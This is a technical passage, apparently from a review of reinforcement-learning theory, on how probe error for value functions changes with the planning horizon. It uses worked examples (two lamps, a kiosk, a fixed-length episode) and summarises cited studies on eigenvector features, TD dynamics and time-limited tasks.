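In a simple example, two lamps switch independently at random. On each step, the slow lamp switches with probability 0.005 and the fast one with probability 0.25. Each lamp adds $+1$ to the reward when it is on and $-1$ when it is off. The transition matrix is symmetric, and the lamps' contributions to the reward are orthogonal eigenvectors of it, with eigenvalues 0.99 (slow) and 0.5 (fast). At $\gamma = 0.9$, the slow component is $1/(1-0.891) = 9.17$ times as large in the value function as in the reward, and the fast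 component is $1/(1-0.45) = 1.82$ times as large.

Now suppose the representation has a single feature, the state of one lamp. The best linear fit captures that lamp's component and misses the other. Because the components are orthogonal, the normalised error is the length of the missing component divided by the length of the whole. For the slow feature at $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $1.82/\sqrt{9.17^2 + 1.82^2} = 0.19$.

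| Horizon | Slow component | Fast component | Error, slow feature only | Error, fast feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0, or H = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| γ = 0.9 | 9.17 | 1.82 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| γ = 0.99 | 50.25 | 1.98 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| H = 10 | 9.56 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| H = 100 | 63.40 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0.9995 |

The error curve for the same task therefore falls or rises depending on which lamp the feature tracks. Neither feature gives any information about how long the run has lasted, because the lamps switch at random and the task never ends. $R^2$ leads to the same conclusion here because the average value is zero.

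In most tasks the average is not zero. When the task never ends, the constant pattern, which has the same number for every state, is always an eigenvector with $\lambda = 1$. Its multiplier is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible. The growth of this constant component produces the fall in normalised error described earlier for mostly positive rewards.

But a pattern that lasts forever does not have to grow. If it flips sign at every step, $\lambda = -1$ and the multiplier is only $1/(1+\gamma)$, because successive rewards cancel. Trains at a kiosk that never closes behave similarly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted value ranges from 4.61 euros just after a train to 34.15 just before one, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, it ranges from 136 to 165. The swing stays near 30 euros while the average rises from 15 to 150, so the timetable accounts for a smaller share of the value even though it remains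 just as predictable.

Splitting the reward this way requires $P$ to have a full set of eigenvectors. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) makes this assumption and calls it standard and generic, since matrices with distinct eigenvalues exist arbitrarily close to any matrix. Countdowns are an exception. In the corridor, multiplying by $P$ three times turns every pattern into zeros, and $P$ has only one eigenvector, up to scaling, for the three states. The same happens in any task where the state includes the number of steps left before a fixed end. The eigenvector formulas can therefore fail in tasks that contain a clock, while the Krylov space still describes these tasks correctly. Parr and colleagues had a related problem in a two-room navigation task, where the best policy gave a matrix without a full set of eigenvectors and the usual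 numerical substitutes were unreliable.

When the eigenvectors exist but are not at right angles, the errors don't combine as they do in the lamp example. Petrik's bound still holds, and for eigenvectors of length 1 it limits the error to at most the sum of $|c_j/(1-\gamma\lambda_j)|$ over the components left out. A slow component with a small coefficient $c_j$ in the reward can therefore add less to the bound than a fast one with a large coefficient.

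Petrik tested this on two connected rooms of 10 by 10 cells, with an agent that moved at random. For a smooth reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the slowest eigenvectors fitted the value better than the Krylov vectors with up to about ten features, but the Krylov vectors did much better with more. For a reward orthogonal to the 190 slowest eigenvectors, features chosen by slowness alone did badly, although this reward was the easiest for every other method to fit. In Petrik's summary, Krylov vectors capture short-term behaviour and eigenvectors capture long-term behaviour.

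The experiments of Parr and colleagues separate the two sources of error. In a chain of 50 states, a small set of eigenvectors of $P$ predicted their own next values perfectly, as the theory requires, but fitted the value function poorly because they could not reproduce the reward. In a version of blackjack with $\gamma = 0.999$, the researchers added smooth patterns called proto-value functions one at a time. These also predicted their own next values almost perfectly, but they did not match the reward until the very last ones were added. In a four-room task from *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), a limited set of eigenvectors gave much lower value error for rewards that varied smoothly across the rooms than for noisy ones.

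Together, these results show that slow features give low error at long horizons only if the slow components make up a large part of the value. Random features have no built-in bias toward slow components, and Zhang, Laroche and colleagues test that case on a simulated chain.

Long horizons can also raise the accuracy an agent needs. *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems* (Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen, 2018) proves bounds on the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, and shows that this gap can collapse at long planning horizons. For an agent walking along a corridor towards a single reward, one step in the wrong direction delays the reward by two steps, which reduces the value by 19% at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 2% at $\gamma = 0.99$. A normalised error of 0.04, like that of the slow lamp at $\gamma = 0.99$, would be twice the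 gap between the agent's two actions.

Lehnert et al. also measured the complexity of the set of optimal value functions that different tasks can have. They used a generalised Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions from a set can match random noise, and found that it depends on the planning horizon but not on the number of states or actions. Because this result covers all tasks together, it does not predict whether one agent's error curve will rise or fall.

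### What training does to the features

The choice of feature in the lamp example was arbitrary, but a deep agent learns its features during training, so the theory of learning may indicate which components to expect.

In the simplest case, a network learns the best possible features for a given set of value functions. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* proves that the $d$ features with the lowest average squared error are the first $d$ principal components, the directions along which the value functions are largest on average. When the set contains one value function per state, each for a reward in that state alone, and the policy acts at random, these directions match the proto-value functions.

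The same theorem applies to a set of horizons. Suppose the lamp agent can use only one feature and must fit the values at $\gamma = 0$, 0.9 and 0.99 with equal weight. The best feature gives the slow lamp a weight of 0.999 and the fast lamp a weight of 0.045. Its normalised errors are 0.67, 0.15 and 0.006, respectively. The values at $\gamma = 0.99$ are so much larger than the others that they almost entirely determine the feature. Sherstan and colleagues limited the same imbalance by rescaling their losses.

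Real agents do not start with the correct value functions. They learn by updating their estimates, and the method of updating matters. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* describes how the error of a table of values shrinks under temporal-difference learning:

$$V_t - V = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}(V_0 - V),$$

where $t$ is training time. A component of the error with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks at the rate $1-\gamma\lambda$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.0199 for the slow lamp and 0.505 for the fast one, so the slow component takes about 25 times as long to learn. Late in training, nearly all the remaining error lies along the slowest patterns, which means that the estimates carry information about how the environment moves from state to state even if there is no reward at all. Training on complete sampled returns (Monte Carlo learning) has no such effect, because every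 component of the error then shrinks at the same rate.

The paper extends this to features by considering a network with infinitely many value outputs whose weights stay fixed at random starting values. Without reward, the span of the features turns towards the slowest eigenvectors, while the features themselves shrink to zero. Giving each output its own random reward prevents this collapse. Under the same assumptions, an agent that trains on several discount factors learns the same features as one that trains on their average. For instance, training half the outputs at $\gamma = 0.5$ and half at 0.99 would be equivalent to using a single discount factor of 0.745, a horizon of about four steps. This does not hold if the outputs for different discount factors start with weights in perpendicular subspaces. The assumption of fixed weights is strong. In a four-room simulation with ten features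 where the weights could also change, the feature plotted in the paper resembled a smooth eigenvector at first but later settled on the least smooth one.

Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, removed that assumption. For environments that look statistically the same forwards and backwards in time, they proved that training the features and weights together steadily reduces a weighted measure of value error. To show that the features themselves become more general, they also had to assume that $P$ is symmetric, that the output weights adapt much faster than the features, and that the network learns the values of many random rewards. Under these conditions, the features move towards the slowest eigenvectors and stop changing only where they can linearly predict their own next values. The guarantee does not extend to a single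 reward, which is what most agents have.

In simulations with 100 random environments, most of which probably broke the symmetry condition, features usually moved in the predicted direction, though not steadily. With 30 states and two features, eight random rewards came close to the best possible result. The benefit was harder to see in DQN, a standard deep agent, where adding random rewards improved the median score across 15 Atari games only marginally over a DQN with a tuned learning rate.

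Some agents also train their features to predict their own next values without using rewards, a method called latent self-prediction. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) analysed this method in linear networks. If the eigenvalues of $P$ are real and positive, training is unstable at any set of $k$ features that predict their own next values, unless those features span the $k$ slowest eigenvectors. This holds even when $P$ is not symmetric. Tests with neural networks on small Atari-like games agreed only partly with the theory.

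Such features may be useless for predicting value. If we add a third lamp that switches with probability 0.001 and has no effect on the reward, its eigenvalue is 0.998, so a network with room for two features would tend to learn the constant pattern and the third lamp. A value probe would then have an $R^2$ of zero at every horizon, even though the features track the slowest process in the environment. Voelcker and colleagues study distractions of this kind, where an irrelevant process runs alongside the one that determines the reward.

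Which patterns count as slow also depends on the policy. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott, 2025) derives features that change as little as possible from one step to the next by solving an eigenvector problem that weights each transition by how often it occurs. An agent that heads straight for its goal therefore gets different features from one that wanders. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same concern about representations built from a single policy's transitions, and proposes building them from the effects of actions instead. A probe that uses features from early in training may therefore be working with the slow components of an old policy rather than those of the current one.

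Most of this theory concerns linear networks or tables with a fixed policy. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved results for a small non-linear network that takes ordinary training steps. They constructed a family of tasks whose expected target is a quadratic function of a $d$-dimensional observation. A single training step with an informative target makes the hidden features track this function better. Updating the features and output weights together produces a response $2(d+1)$ times as large as updating only the output weights does.

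Li and colleagues also studied how the signal travels back through an episode of $H$ steps. Well before the estimates for late steps are accurate, they provide useful targets for earlier steps that have no rewards, and the number of updates needed grows roughly in proportion to $Hd$. But these proofs use a separate network for each step of the episode. No network has to distinguish one step from another, so the results do not show that a shared representation would learn to encode time.

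### From discount factors back to reward timing

A single discounted value does not determine when the rewards arrive, but values at many discount factors do. Write $e_n(s)$ for the reward that the agent expects on the $n$th step after state $s$, which is the entry for $s$ in $P^{n-1}\mathbf r$. Then

$$v_\gamma(s) = \sum_{n\ge1} \gamma^{\,n-1} e_n(s) = \sum_{n\ge1} e^{-k(n-1)} e_n(s), \qquad k = -\log\gamma .$$

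As a function of $k$, this is a discrete Laplace transform, or Z-transform, of the expected rewards over future time. It has an exact inverse, because at $\gamma = 0$ the value is $e_1$, its slope is $e_2$, half its second derivative is $e_3$, and so on.

In *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020) used this property to model how the brain might learn about future rewards, which researchers can test by recording dopamine neurons. The model contains many simple learners, each with its own discount factor, and a fixed linear transformation turns their values into an estimate of the expected reward at each future step. In one simulation, the task suddenly became shorter, which removed a late reward. The model could correct its values at once by leaving out the rewards after the new end, while the comparison learner had to relearn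 its values.

The inverse recovers only the timing of one kind of reward. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives a maze example in which the value of a state is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is its distance from the goal. Two states at the same distance have the same value at every discount factor, so no number of horizons can separate them. Values for many different rewards can separate them, and Letcher and colleagues proved that values for enough reward functions determine the transition probabilities. They recovered these probabilities almost perfectly in three versions of a four-room task, using 1, 4 and 20 goals, with 20 used for the most random version.

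Even for one reward, inverting the transform is difficult in practice. Suppose that an episode has three steps left and that the values at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.95 and 0.99 are known. Solving the three equations gives the reward expected on the third step:

$$e_3 \approx 222\,v_{0.9} - 500\,v_{0.95} + 278\,v_{0.99}.$$

An error of 0.01 in the middle value changes the answer by 5. The coefficients are huge because the three discount factors weight the rewards in nearly the same way, so the timing appears only in small differences between the values. Spreading the discount factors out to 0, 0.5 and 0.9 makes the coefficients 100 times smaller. Wider spacing works for the first few steps but not for distant ones. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward on step 50 counts for only 0.6% of its size, so information about it must come from discount factors close to 1, which are also close to each other.

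The effect is clear with two states. From the first, a reward of 1 is certain to arrive on step 50. From the second, it arrives on step 49 or step 51 with equal probability. Their discounted values differ by

$$\tfrac12\,\gamma^{48}(1-\gamma)^2,$$

which is largest at $\gamma = 0.96$ and even there is only 0.00011. If the reward arrives on step 5, or on step 4 or 6, the largest difference is 0.017, about 150 times as much.

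A practical decoder therefore needs a penalty that favours small or smooth estimates, like the one in ridge regression. Tano and colleagues note that the penalty in their decoder makes estimates less precise further into the future. If decoding an agent's values produces a blurred picture of distant rewards, the blur may come from the decoder rather than the agent. Running the same decoder on exact values with similar noise added would show how much blur to expect.

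The coefficients above also combine the weights of three discounted probes into a probe for the third reward, but they magnify every error in those weights. Low errors at several long discount factors are therefore weak evidence that the features contain precise reward timing. In the example with step 50, a representation could give both states the same features with almost no effect on a discounted probe at any $\gamma$. Fixed horizons avoid this problem because subtracting two neighbouring values at most doubles the largest error. At $H = 49$, the two states have values of 0 and 0.5, so a probe that cannot separate them must be wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them.

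## Reading the curve of probe error against horizon

In a task with no time limit and unchanging rules, the value at every horizon depends only on the state, provided the policy does too. Features that identify the state can therefore fit every horizon without encoding how long the episode has lasted. They may still contain information about the time to the next reward, but a low error curve in such a task is not evidence that they encode elapsed time.

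With a limit of $T$ steps, long-horizon value also depends on the remaining time, and the probe becomes informative. Rewards that change with time have a similar effect. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to pick up a ball in a small grid world within 32 steps. Success on step $t$ earned a reward of $1 - 0.9t/32$. An agent about to pick up the ball can expect 0.97 on step 1 but 0.1 on step 32, so even the one-step value depends on the time step.

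### A reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps

Consider again an agent that earns 1 on every step of an episode that always lasts $T = 1{,}000$ steps. The pole-balancing task of Pardo and colleagues has this form once the agent never drops the pole. The $H$-step value is $\min(H, \text{remaining time})$. Let $h = H/T$, and let $u$ be the remaining time as a fraction of $T$, so that the target is $T\min(h,u)$. If the experimenter samples states evenly over the episode, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. (The formulas below treat time as continuous, which slightly changes the results at the shortest horizons.)

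Suppose the features contain no information about time. The best fit is then a constant, the average target. In units of $T$, the target has

$$\text{mean } h - \tfrac{h^2}{2}, \qquad \text{mean square } \tfrac{h^2(3-2h)}{3}, \qquad \text{variance } \tfrac{h^3(4-3h)}{12}.$$

The normalised error of the constant is the square root of the variance divided by the mean square:

$$\text{NRE} = \sqrt{\frac{h(4-3h)}{4(3-2h)}}.$$

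This gives about 0.06 at $H = 10$, 0.18 at 100 and 0.50 at 1,000. $R^2$ is 0 at all three.

Now suppose that one feature is an exact clock, equal to $u$. Its variance is $1/12$ and its covariance with the target is $h^2(3-2h)/12$. Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives

$$R^2 = \frac{h(3-2h)^2}{4-3h}, \qquad 1-R^2 = \frac{4(1-h)^3}{4-3h}.$$

This formula gives the scores mentioned earlier for the same feature, which rise from 0.02 at $H = 10$ to 1 at 1,000.

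The fit is poor at short horizons, even though time is perfectly encoded, because the target has a bend that a straight line cannot follow. At $H = 100$, the target stays at 100 for the first 900 steps and then falls by 1 per step. The best straight line starts at 109 and falls by only 0.028 per step, so it still predicts 81 at the end, where the true value is 0. Adding a feature that stays at zero until 100 steps remain and then rises by 1 per step would fix this. Networks with rectified units (which output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it) can compute such a feature, but each horizon needs a bend in a different place.

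### How the error measure changes the shape

The root mean squared error (RMSE) of the clock's fit is $T\,[h(1-h)]^{3/2}/\sqrt3$, which is the same at $H = 300$ and $H = 700$. The table compares it with the other measures.

| Horizon | RMSE, no clock | RMSE, clock | NRE, no clock | NRE, clock | R², clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 17.6 | 15.6 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
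| 300 | 83.5 | 55.6 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 161 | 72 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 289 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

For the same feature and fits, the RMSE peaks at $H = 500$, the normalised error peaks near $H = 293$, and $R^2$ improves throughout. Someone who plotted only the normalised error up to $H = 300$ would conclude that the representation gets worse as the horizon grows.

The normalised error can also move in the opposite direction without any change in what the features contain. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, describe a loop of three states, A to B to C and back to A, with a reward of 3 for leaving A and no time limit. They use a standard result that splits the discounted value into an offset, which is the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, and a part that depends on the state:

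| | A | B | C | NRE of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 0.18 |
| γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 0.09 |
| γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 | 0.008 |

The offset grows from 5 to 100, while the differences between states hardly change. A constant prediction therefore seems to improve more than twentyfold, even though it cannot distinguish the states. In the time-limited example, the normalised error of a constant prediction rises instead, and only the tasks account for this difference.

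Naik and colleagues also note that adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every value. For tasks without a time limit, a quick check is to add a constant to the rewards and recompute the curve. If the shape changes, it depended on an arbitrary choice of zero. An $R^2$ curve keeps its shape if the probe has an intercept. Without one, the probe has to represent the offset using the features, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ an error of 1% in the offset is as large as the value differences that matter. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) warns of the same problem in agents that approximate the offset separately for each state.

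The check does not work in a task with a time limit. A constant reward $c$ per step, even a small bonus for staying alive, adds $c\min(H, \text{remaining time})$ to the value, so long-horizon value depends on the time remaining.

Some studies use other names for measures like $R^2$. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) fits ridge probes to a drone agent's memory, standardises each target and reports 1 minus the mean squared error on 250 held-out random seeds. This equals $R^2$ if the targets have mean 0 and variance 1 on the held-out data. The paper then averages the scores over its targets, which is convenient for a summary, but averaging over horizons would hide the shape of a curve. The average $R^2$ of the clock over the five horizons in the table is 0.52, although the fit is nearly useless at one end and perfect at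 the other.

The choice of states affects the curve as much as the choice of measure. If the experimenter uses only the last 100 steps of each episode, the clock's $R^2$ at $H = 100$ rises from 0.21 to 1, because the bend lies outside the data. With only the first 500 steps, the 100-step value never varies and $R^2$ is undefined. An agent's skill also affects the curve, because its actions determine which states it visits. Pardo and colleagues observed that agents reach the time limit more often as they improve, which gives later checkpoints a different mix of remaining times. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) handles a similar problem by probing twice, once on the agent's own episodes and once on random play. A probe used only on the agent's own episodes cannot distinguish features that track the state from behaviour that keeps the agent in a few states.

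In the rest of this section, "error" means $1-R^2$, the share of variance that the probe fails to explain.

### Error that rises with the horizon

The natural reading of a rising curve is that the features describe the present situation but lack the remaining time. The example produces such a curve if half of the episodes give a reward of 2 per step and the other half give none, which keeps the average at 1. The features then need to contain the reward rate as well. The table shows the $R^2$ of three representations.

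| Features | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 500 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Rate and remaining time | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Rate, remaining time and their product | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Without a clock, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.40, but it also rises, to 0.20, when the features contain both the rate and the remaining time exactly. This is because the 1,000-step value is the rate multiplied by the remaining time, and a linear probe can only add the two. Tucker and colleagues built this multiplication into the formula outside their network, so an agent could realistically have an accurate value estimate that a linear probe cannot reproduce.

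An experimenter can tell these cases apart by giving the probe the true remaining time as an extra input. In the example, this raises the $R^2$ of the first representation at $H = 1{,}000$ from 0.60 to 0.80, which shows that the representation lacked this information. The second representation stays at 0.80 and improves only when the probe also receives products of pairs of features, which shows that the two pieces of information were present but separate.

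The features may instead lack something about the state that matters only in the long run, like the slow lamp in the eigenvector account. To test this, the experimenter can fit and score the probe on states with the same remaining time, such as 500 steps, so that all differences in value come from the state. If the error stays high, the features lack information about the state. In the example, the rate alone gives an $R^2$ of 1 on these states, so the missing information must concern time.

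Target noise can also make the error rise with the horizon, and two rollouts per state are enough to estimate how much of the rise it explains. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the average normalised error rose with the discount factor. Noise cannot be the reason, because they computed every value exactly. They report that the trend was much clearer without normalisation. Dividing by the size of the value function can hide part of a rise, as the growing offset in the three-state loop shows. They do not claim that the error must always rise with the discount factor.

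### Error that falls with the horizon

The exact clock in the original example produces a falling curve, with an error of 0.98 at $H = 10$ and 0 at $H = 1{,}000$. However, the representation is not limited to long-term information, because its feature gives the remaining time exactly, and that is all there is to know in this task.

To test whether a bend causes the short-horizon error, the experimenter can refit the probe on only the states with fewer than $H$ steps left. The target is then the remaining time itself, so the clock's $R^2$ at $H = 100$ rises to 1, while features without a clock stay at 0. This requires enough data near the end of episodes, and at $H = 10$ only about 1% of the evenly sampled states qualify.

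The error curve may also fall for reasons unrelated to the end of the episode. Slow features predict long-horizon value well when slow components make up most of it. If long-horizon $R^2$ is still high among states with the same time left, such as 500 steps, the features predict long-horizon value from other information about the state, not only the time left.

Noise usually raises probe error more at long horizons, but it can raise it more at short ones. In the version with two reward rates, suppose that each reward also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The true one-step values have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 100, so even perfect features get an $R^2$ of only about 0.01 against single returns. Lasting differences between episodes add up faster than independent noise. At $H = 100$, away from the end of the episode, the variance of the true values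 is 10,000 times larger, while the noise variance is only 100 times larger. Both are now 10,000, so the highest possible $R^2$ is 0.5. A falling curve therefore needs the same noise check as a rising one.

Even if a network does track elapsed time, it may not have learned to do so. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, a linear probe predicted the time step from the internal state of recurrent agents with an $R^2$ of 0.84 after training. But the probe already reached 0.52 in the same networks before training, because the state drifts as observations come in. Such drift could produce a falling error curve in a task like the example, so the untrained network's curve belongs on the same plot.

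### A flat curve with low error

If the error is close to zero at every horizon, the features linearly determine the expected reward on each future step. This is a strong result in a task with a time limit, but several less interesting causes can also produce such low error.

Part of the curve may be flat by definition, because all horizons at least as long as the episode have the same target. Zhang and colleagues trained some agents on all horizons up to 1,024 in tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, so the last 25 horizons shared a single target, and agreement between them adds no evidence.

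The agent may also have trained on many horizons. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes a version of the Rainbow agent that learns values for many discount factors at once but acts using only one of them. In a network of this kind, each value is a linear output of the shared features, so low probe error at the trained horizons mostly confirms that training worked. Probing at horizons well outside the trained range is a better test.

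Sherstan, Kartal and colleagues (2020), in *Work in Progress*, give a reason to expect some of this even with a single discount factor. An accurate discounted value depends on the expected reward at every future step, so in principle values at all horizons depend on the same information. They add that discounting gives near-term rewards more weight, so training concentrates on the features that predict them. Their argument is about which information an agent needs, and the agent can still store that information in a form that suits only one horizon.

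In a time-limited task, a probe can reach low error at long horizons only if something in the representation tracks the remaining time. The network may not have learned to keep track of time itself, because the time step may be an input, or the observations may correlate with it, as the distance travelled by a running robot does. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the robot runs at a constant speed, then distance, elapsed time and remaining time are all linear functions of each other, and no probe can distinguish them.

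The experimenter has to break these links. One way is to end a random half of the episodes after 600 steps without any warning in the observations. In the example, a feature that tracks elapsed time then has an $R^2$ of only 0.55 at $H = 1{,}000$, down from 1, because 500 steps into an episode there may be 100 or 500 steps left. If the agent receives the remaining time, a feature that tracks it keeps its $R^2$ of 1.

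Pausing an agent separates elapsed time from task progress. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) studied robots that had to pick up and place a cube a set number of times. In the training demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy. They then made the robot stand still for 5 seconds (100 simulation steps) at two points in each episode. Success fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 episodes, mostly because the robot stopped too early, as if it had already done more repetitions. For a value probe, the same intervention would add 200 steps to the elapsed time without changing distance or progress, so a feature that tracks only distance would overestimate the remaining time.

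When episodes vary in length, the probe also needs a stronger baseline than a constant. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe on language models' internal features to predict how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model still had to write. They compared the probe with the best constant guess and with a countdown, which estimates the total length once at the start and then subtracts 1 per token. For one model's answers to school maths problems, the average error was 70 tokens for the constant, 44 for the countdown and 37 for the probe. The probe beat the constant in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but it beat the countdown by more than one token in only 13.

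In reinforcement learning, the corresponding baseline would predict value from the features at the first step and the number of steps since then. If the probe does no better than this baseline, the later features contain no additional linear information about how the episode is going. In the fixed-length example, the baseline is perfect at $H = 1{,}000$, so no features could improve on it.

Finally, the targets may be wrong. If they come from the agent's own critic and the critic doesn't observe the remaining time, then features with no information about time can fit them perfectly. In a grid world from Pardo and colleagues, episodes last at most 3 steps, each move gives a reward of $-1$, and reaching one goal adds 50. Two moves away from that goal, the true value is 47.5 if at least two steps remain and $-1$ if the agent moves with only one step left. An agent that doesn't observe the remaining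 time estimates roughly 31.3 in both cases. Using these estimates as targets removes the dependence on time and makes the error look low. Comparing the targets with rollouts from the same cell at different remaining times would reveal the problem.

### A flat curve with high error

In the original example, features without time information produce a flat curve with an error of 1. A constant critic, like the one Pardo and colleagues found in their agents without a clock, is consistent with such features but does not prove that the features lack time information. The output layer may give zero weight to a feature that contains the time, which is one reason to probe the features and not only the output.

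The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose the only feature is a scrambled count, which assigns a distinct code to each number of remaining steps, in random order. The expected $R^2$ of a linear probe is about 0.001 at every horizon, although a lookup table could recover the time perfectly. Real features are unlikely to be this extreme, but *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a milder version. In a navigation task, the researchers reused features from earlier training to learn new tasks. None of the reused representations did better than learning from scratch when the value function was linear, but transfer improved significantly with a non-linear one.

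A small non-linear network fitted to the same frozen features can detect information that a linear probe misses, but the network might compute the answer itself. For comparison, the experimenter should fit an identical network to the raw observations and another to the features of an untrained agent. Only a clear advantage for the trained features suggests that training put the information there.

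A probe can have high error at every horizon for reasons that have little to do with time, such as collapsed features or too large a penalty on the probe. The feature rank and the error on the training episodes help identify these problems. Probing an agent that cannot track time also gives a baseline for the scores to expect when there is no temporal information to find. When Reveron-Fonseca trained the same recurrent network with its internal state erased at every step, the $R^2$ for the time step was 0.04, and it was below zero for the raw observations.

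### A dip at the training horizon

As explained earlier, an agent with an accurate critic should have a low error at its own training horizon. How much the error rises on either side depends on how specialised the features are. In the original example, suppose the agent trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ and its only feature is the correct value, $100(1 - 0.99^r)$ with $r$ steps left. A linear probe for discounted values then gets these results:

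| Target γ | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.32 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The error dips to zero at the training horizon, even though the feature has a different value for every number of remaining steps. A dip may therefore mean that the agent represents time on a scale that suits one horizon, and it does not show that the agent represents only that horizon. The feature here changes quickly near the end of the episode and very little at the start. With 500 steps left, one more step changes it by less than 0.01, so a little noise would hide the difference.

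The dip is also wide. Halving the horizon from 100 steps to 50 ($\gamma = 0.98$), or doubling it to 200 ($\gamma = 0.995$), still gives an $R^2$ of about 0.9. A study that tests only nearby discount factors could easily report a flat, low curve for this feature.

Some indirect evidence suggests that deep agents specialise in this way. Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value-Improvement Path* that deep agents overfit their features to the current value function, making them less suitable for the value functions of later, better policies. When they also trained an agent to predict the values of its earlier policies, its mean and median Atari scores roughly doubled. However, their argument concerns a series of policies, and a representation that generalises poorly to the next policy might still generalise well to other horizons.

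The error can dip at some horizons without any specialisation. Except near closing time, the kiosk's 20-minute and 40-minute values are constant, so the RMSE falls to zero at those horizons no matter how the agent trained. An agent that optimises for rewards over about 100 steps may also behave in ways that make its 100-step value unusually easy to predict. If the targets come from the agent's critic, which is a linear function of the features, the error at the training horizon is zero even when the critic is wrong.

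To separate these explanations, the experimenter can train several agents that differ only in their discount factor and run them all on the same recorded episodes from one policy, so that every agent has the same states and targets. If each agent's error is lowest near its own training horizon, the features are specialised. If all the curves dip at the same horizon, the cause is the task or the recorded policy. Recording a second set of episodes with a different policy separates these two causes, because a dip that comes from the policy should move or disappear.

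## Experiments that vary the horizon under controlled conditions

When an agent trains at a different horizon, its features, its policy and the states it visits can all change. Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect on the features, using a simulation with random features and training runs that varied the horizon of the critic (the part of the agent that estimates value). They started from the observation that engineers usually judge an agent by its undiscounted return but train its critic with a discount factor below 1. This biases the critic but often improves performance. They suspected that long-horizon values are harder to represent.

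### Random features on a chain of states

The simulated task is a chain of 100 states, each leading to the next, with a random reward between 0 and 1 for every transition. Each state has 30 random features between −1 and 1. To create aliasing, Zhang and colleagues picked between 40% and 90% of the states at random and replaced each one's features with a copy of another state's. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature and calculated the normalised representation error for discount factors $\gamma$ from about 0.8 to 1. The error, averaged over 10,000 draws of features and rewards, rose with $\gamma$. They concluded that, in this task, fewer representations are good when $\gamma$ is large.

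The aliasing probably causes this trend. The paper reports no run without aliasing, but we can calculate the expected result. Each random feature is as likely to be positive as negative, so flipping the signs of all of one state's features gives an equally likely set. On average, the features therefore fit a value function equally well whether it gives two particular states similar or opposite values. With $K$ features and $N$ states, the best linear fit then captures an average share $K/N$ of the sum of squares of any value function. Here that share is 30%, so the normalised error without aliasing would be about $\sqrt{0.7} = 0.84$ at every discount factor.

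Aliased features make one pattern easier to fit, a constant value across states. States with the same features get the same prediction, which adds no error if their values are equal. With 90% aliasing there are ten distinct feature vectors before the noise, and 30 weights can easily give all ten the same output. With 40% aliasing there are 60 distinct vectors, too many for 30 weights to do this. This also explains why the error fell as aliasing increased, a trend that Zhang and colleagues call an artifact of how they generated the values.

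Because the simulation picks the aliased states at random, the features on average favour no pattern other than a constant. The normalised error therefore depends on $\gamma$ only through the constant share of the value function. At $\gamma = 0.8$, most states have a value near 2.5. At $\gamma = 1$, the value falls from about 50 at the start of the chain to almost nothing at the end. The table shows what the set-up implies, with approximate figures for 90% aliasing.

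| γ | Constant share of squared value | NRE, no aliasing | NRE, 90% aliased | R² with a constant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 91% | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 81% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

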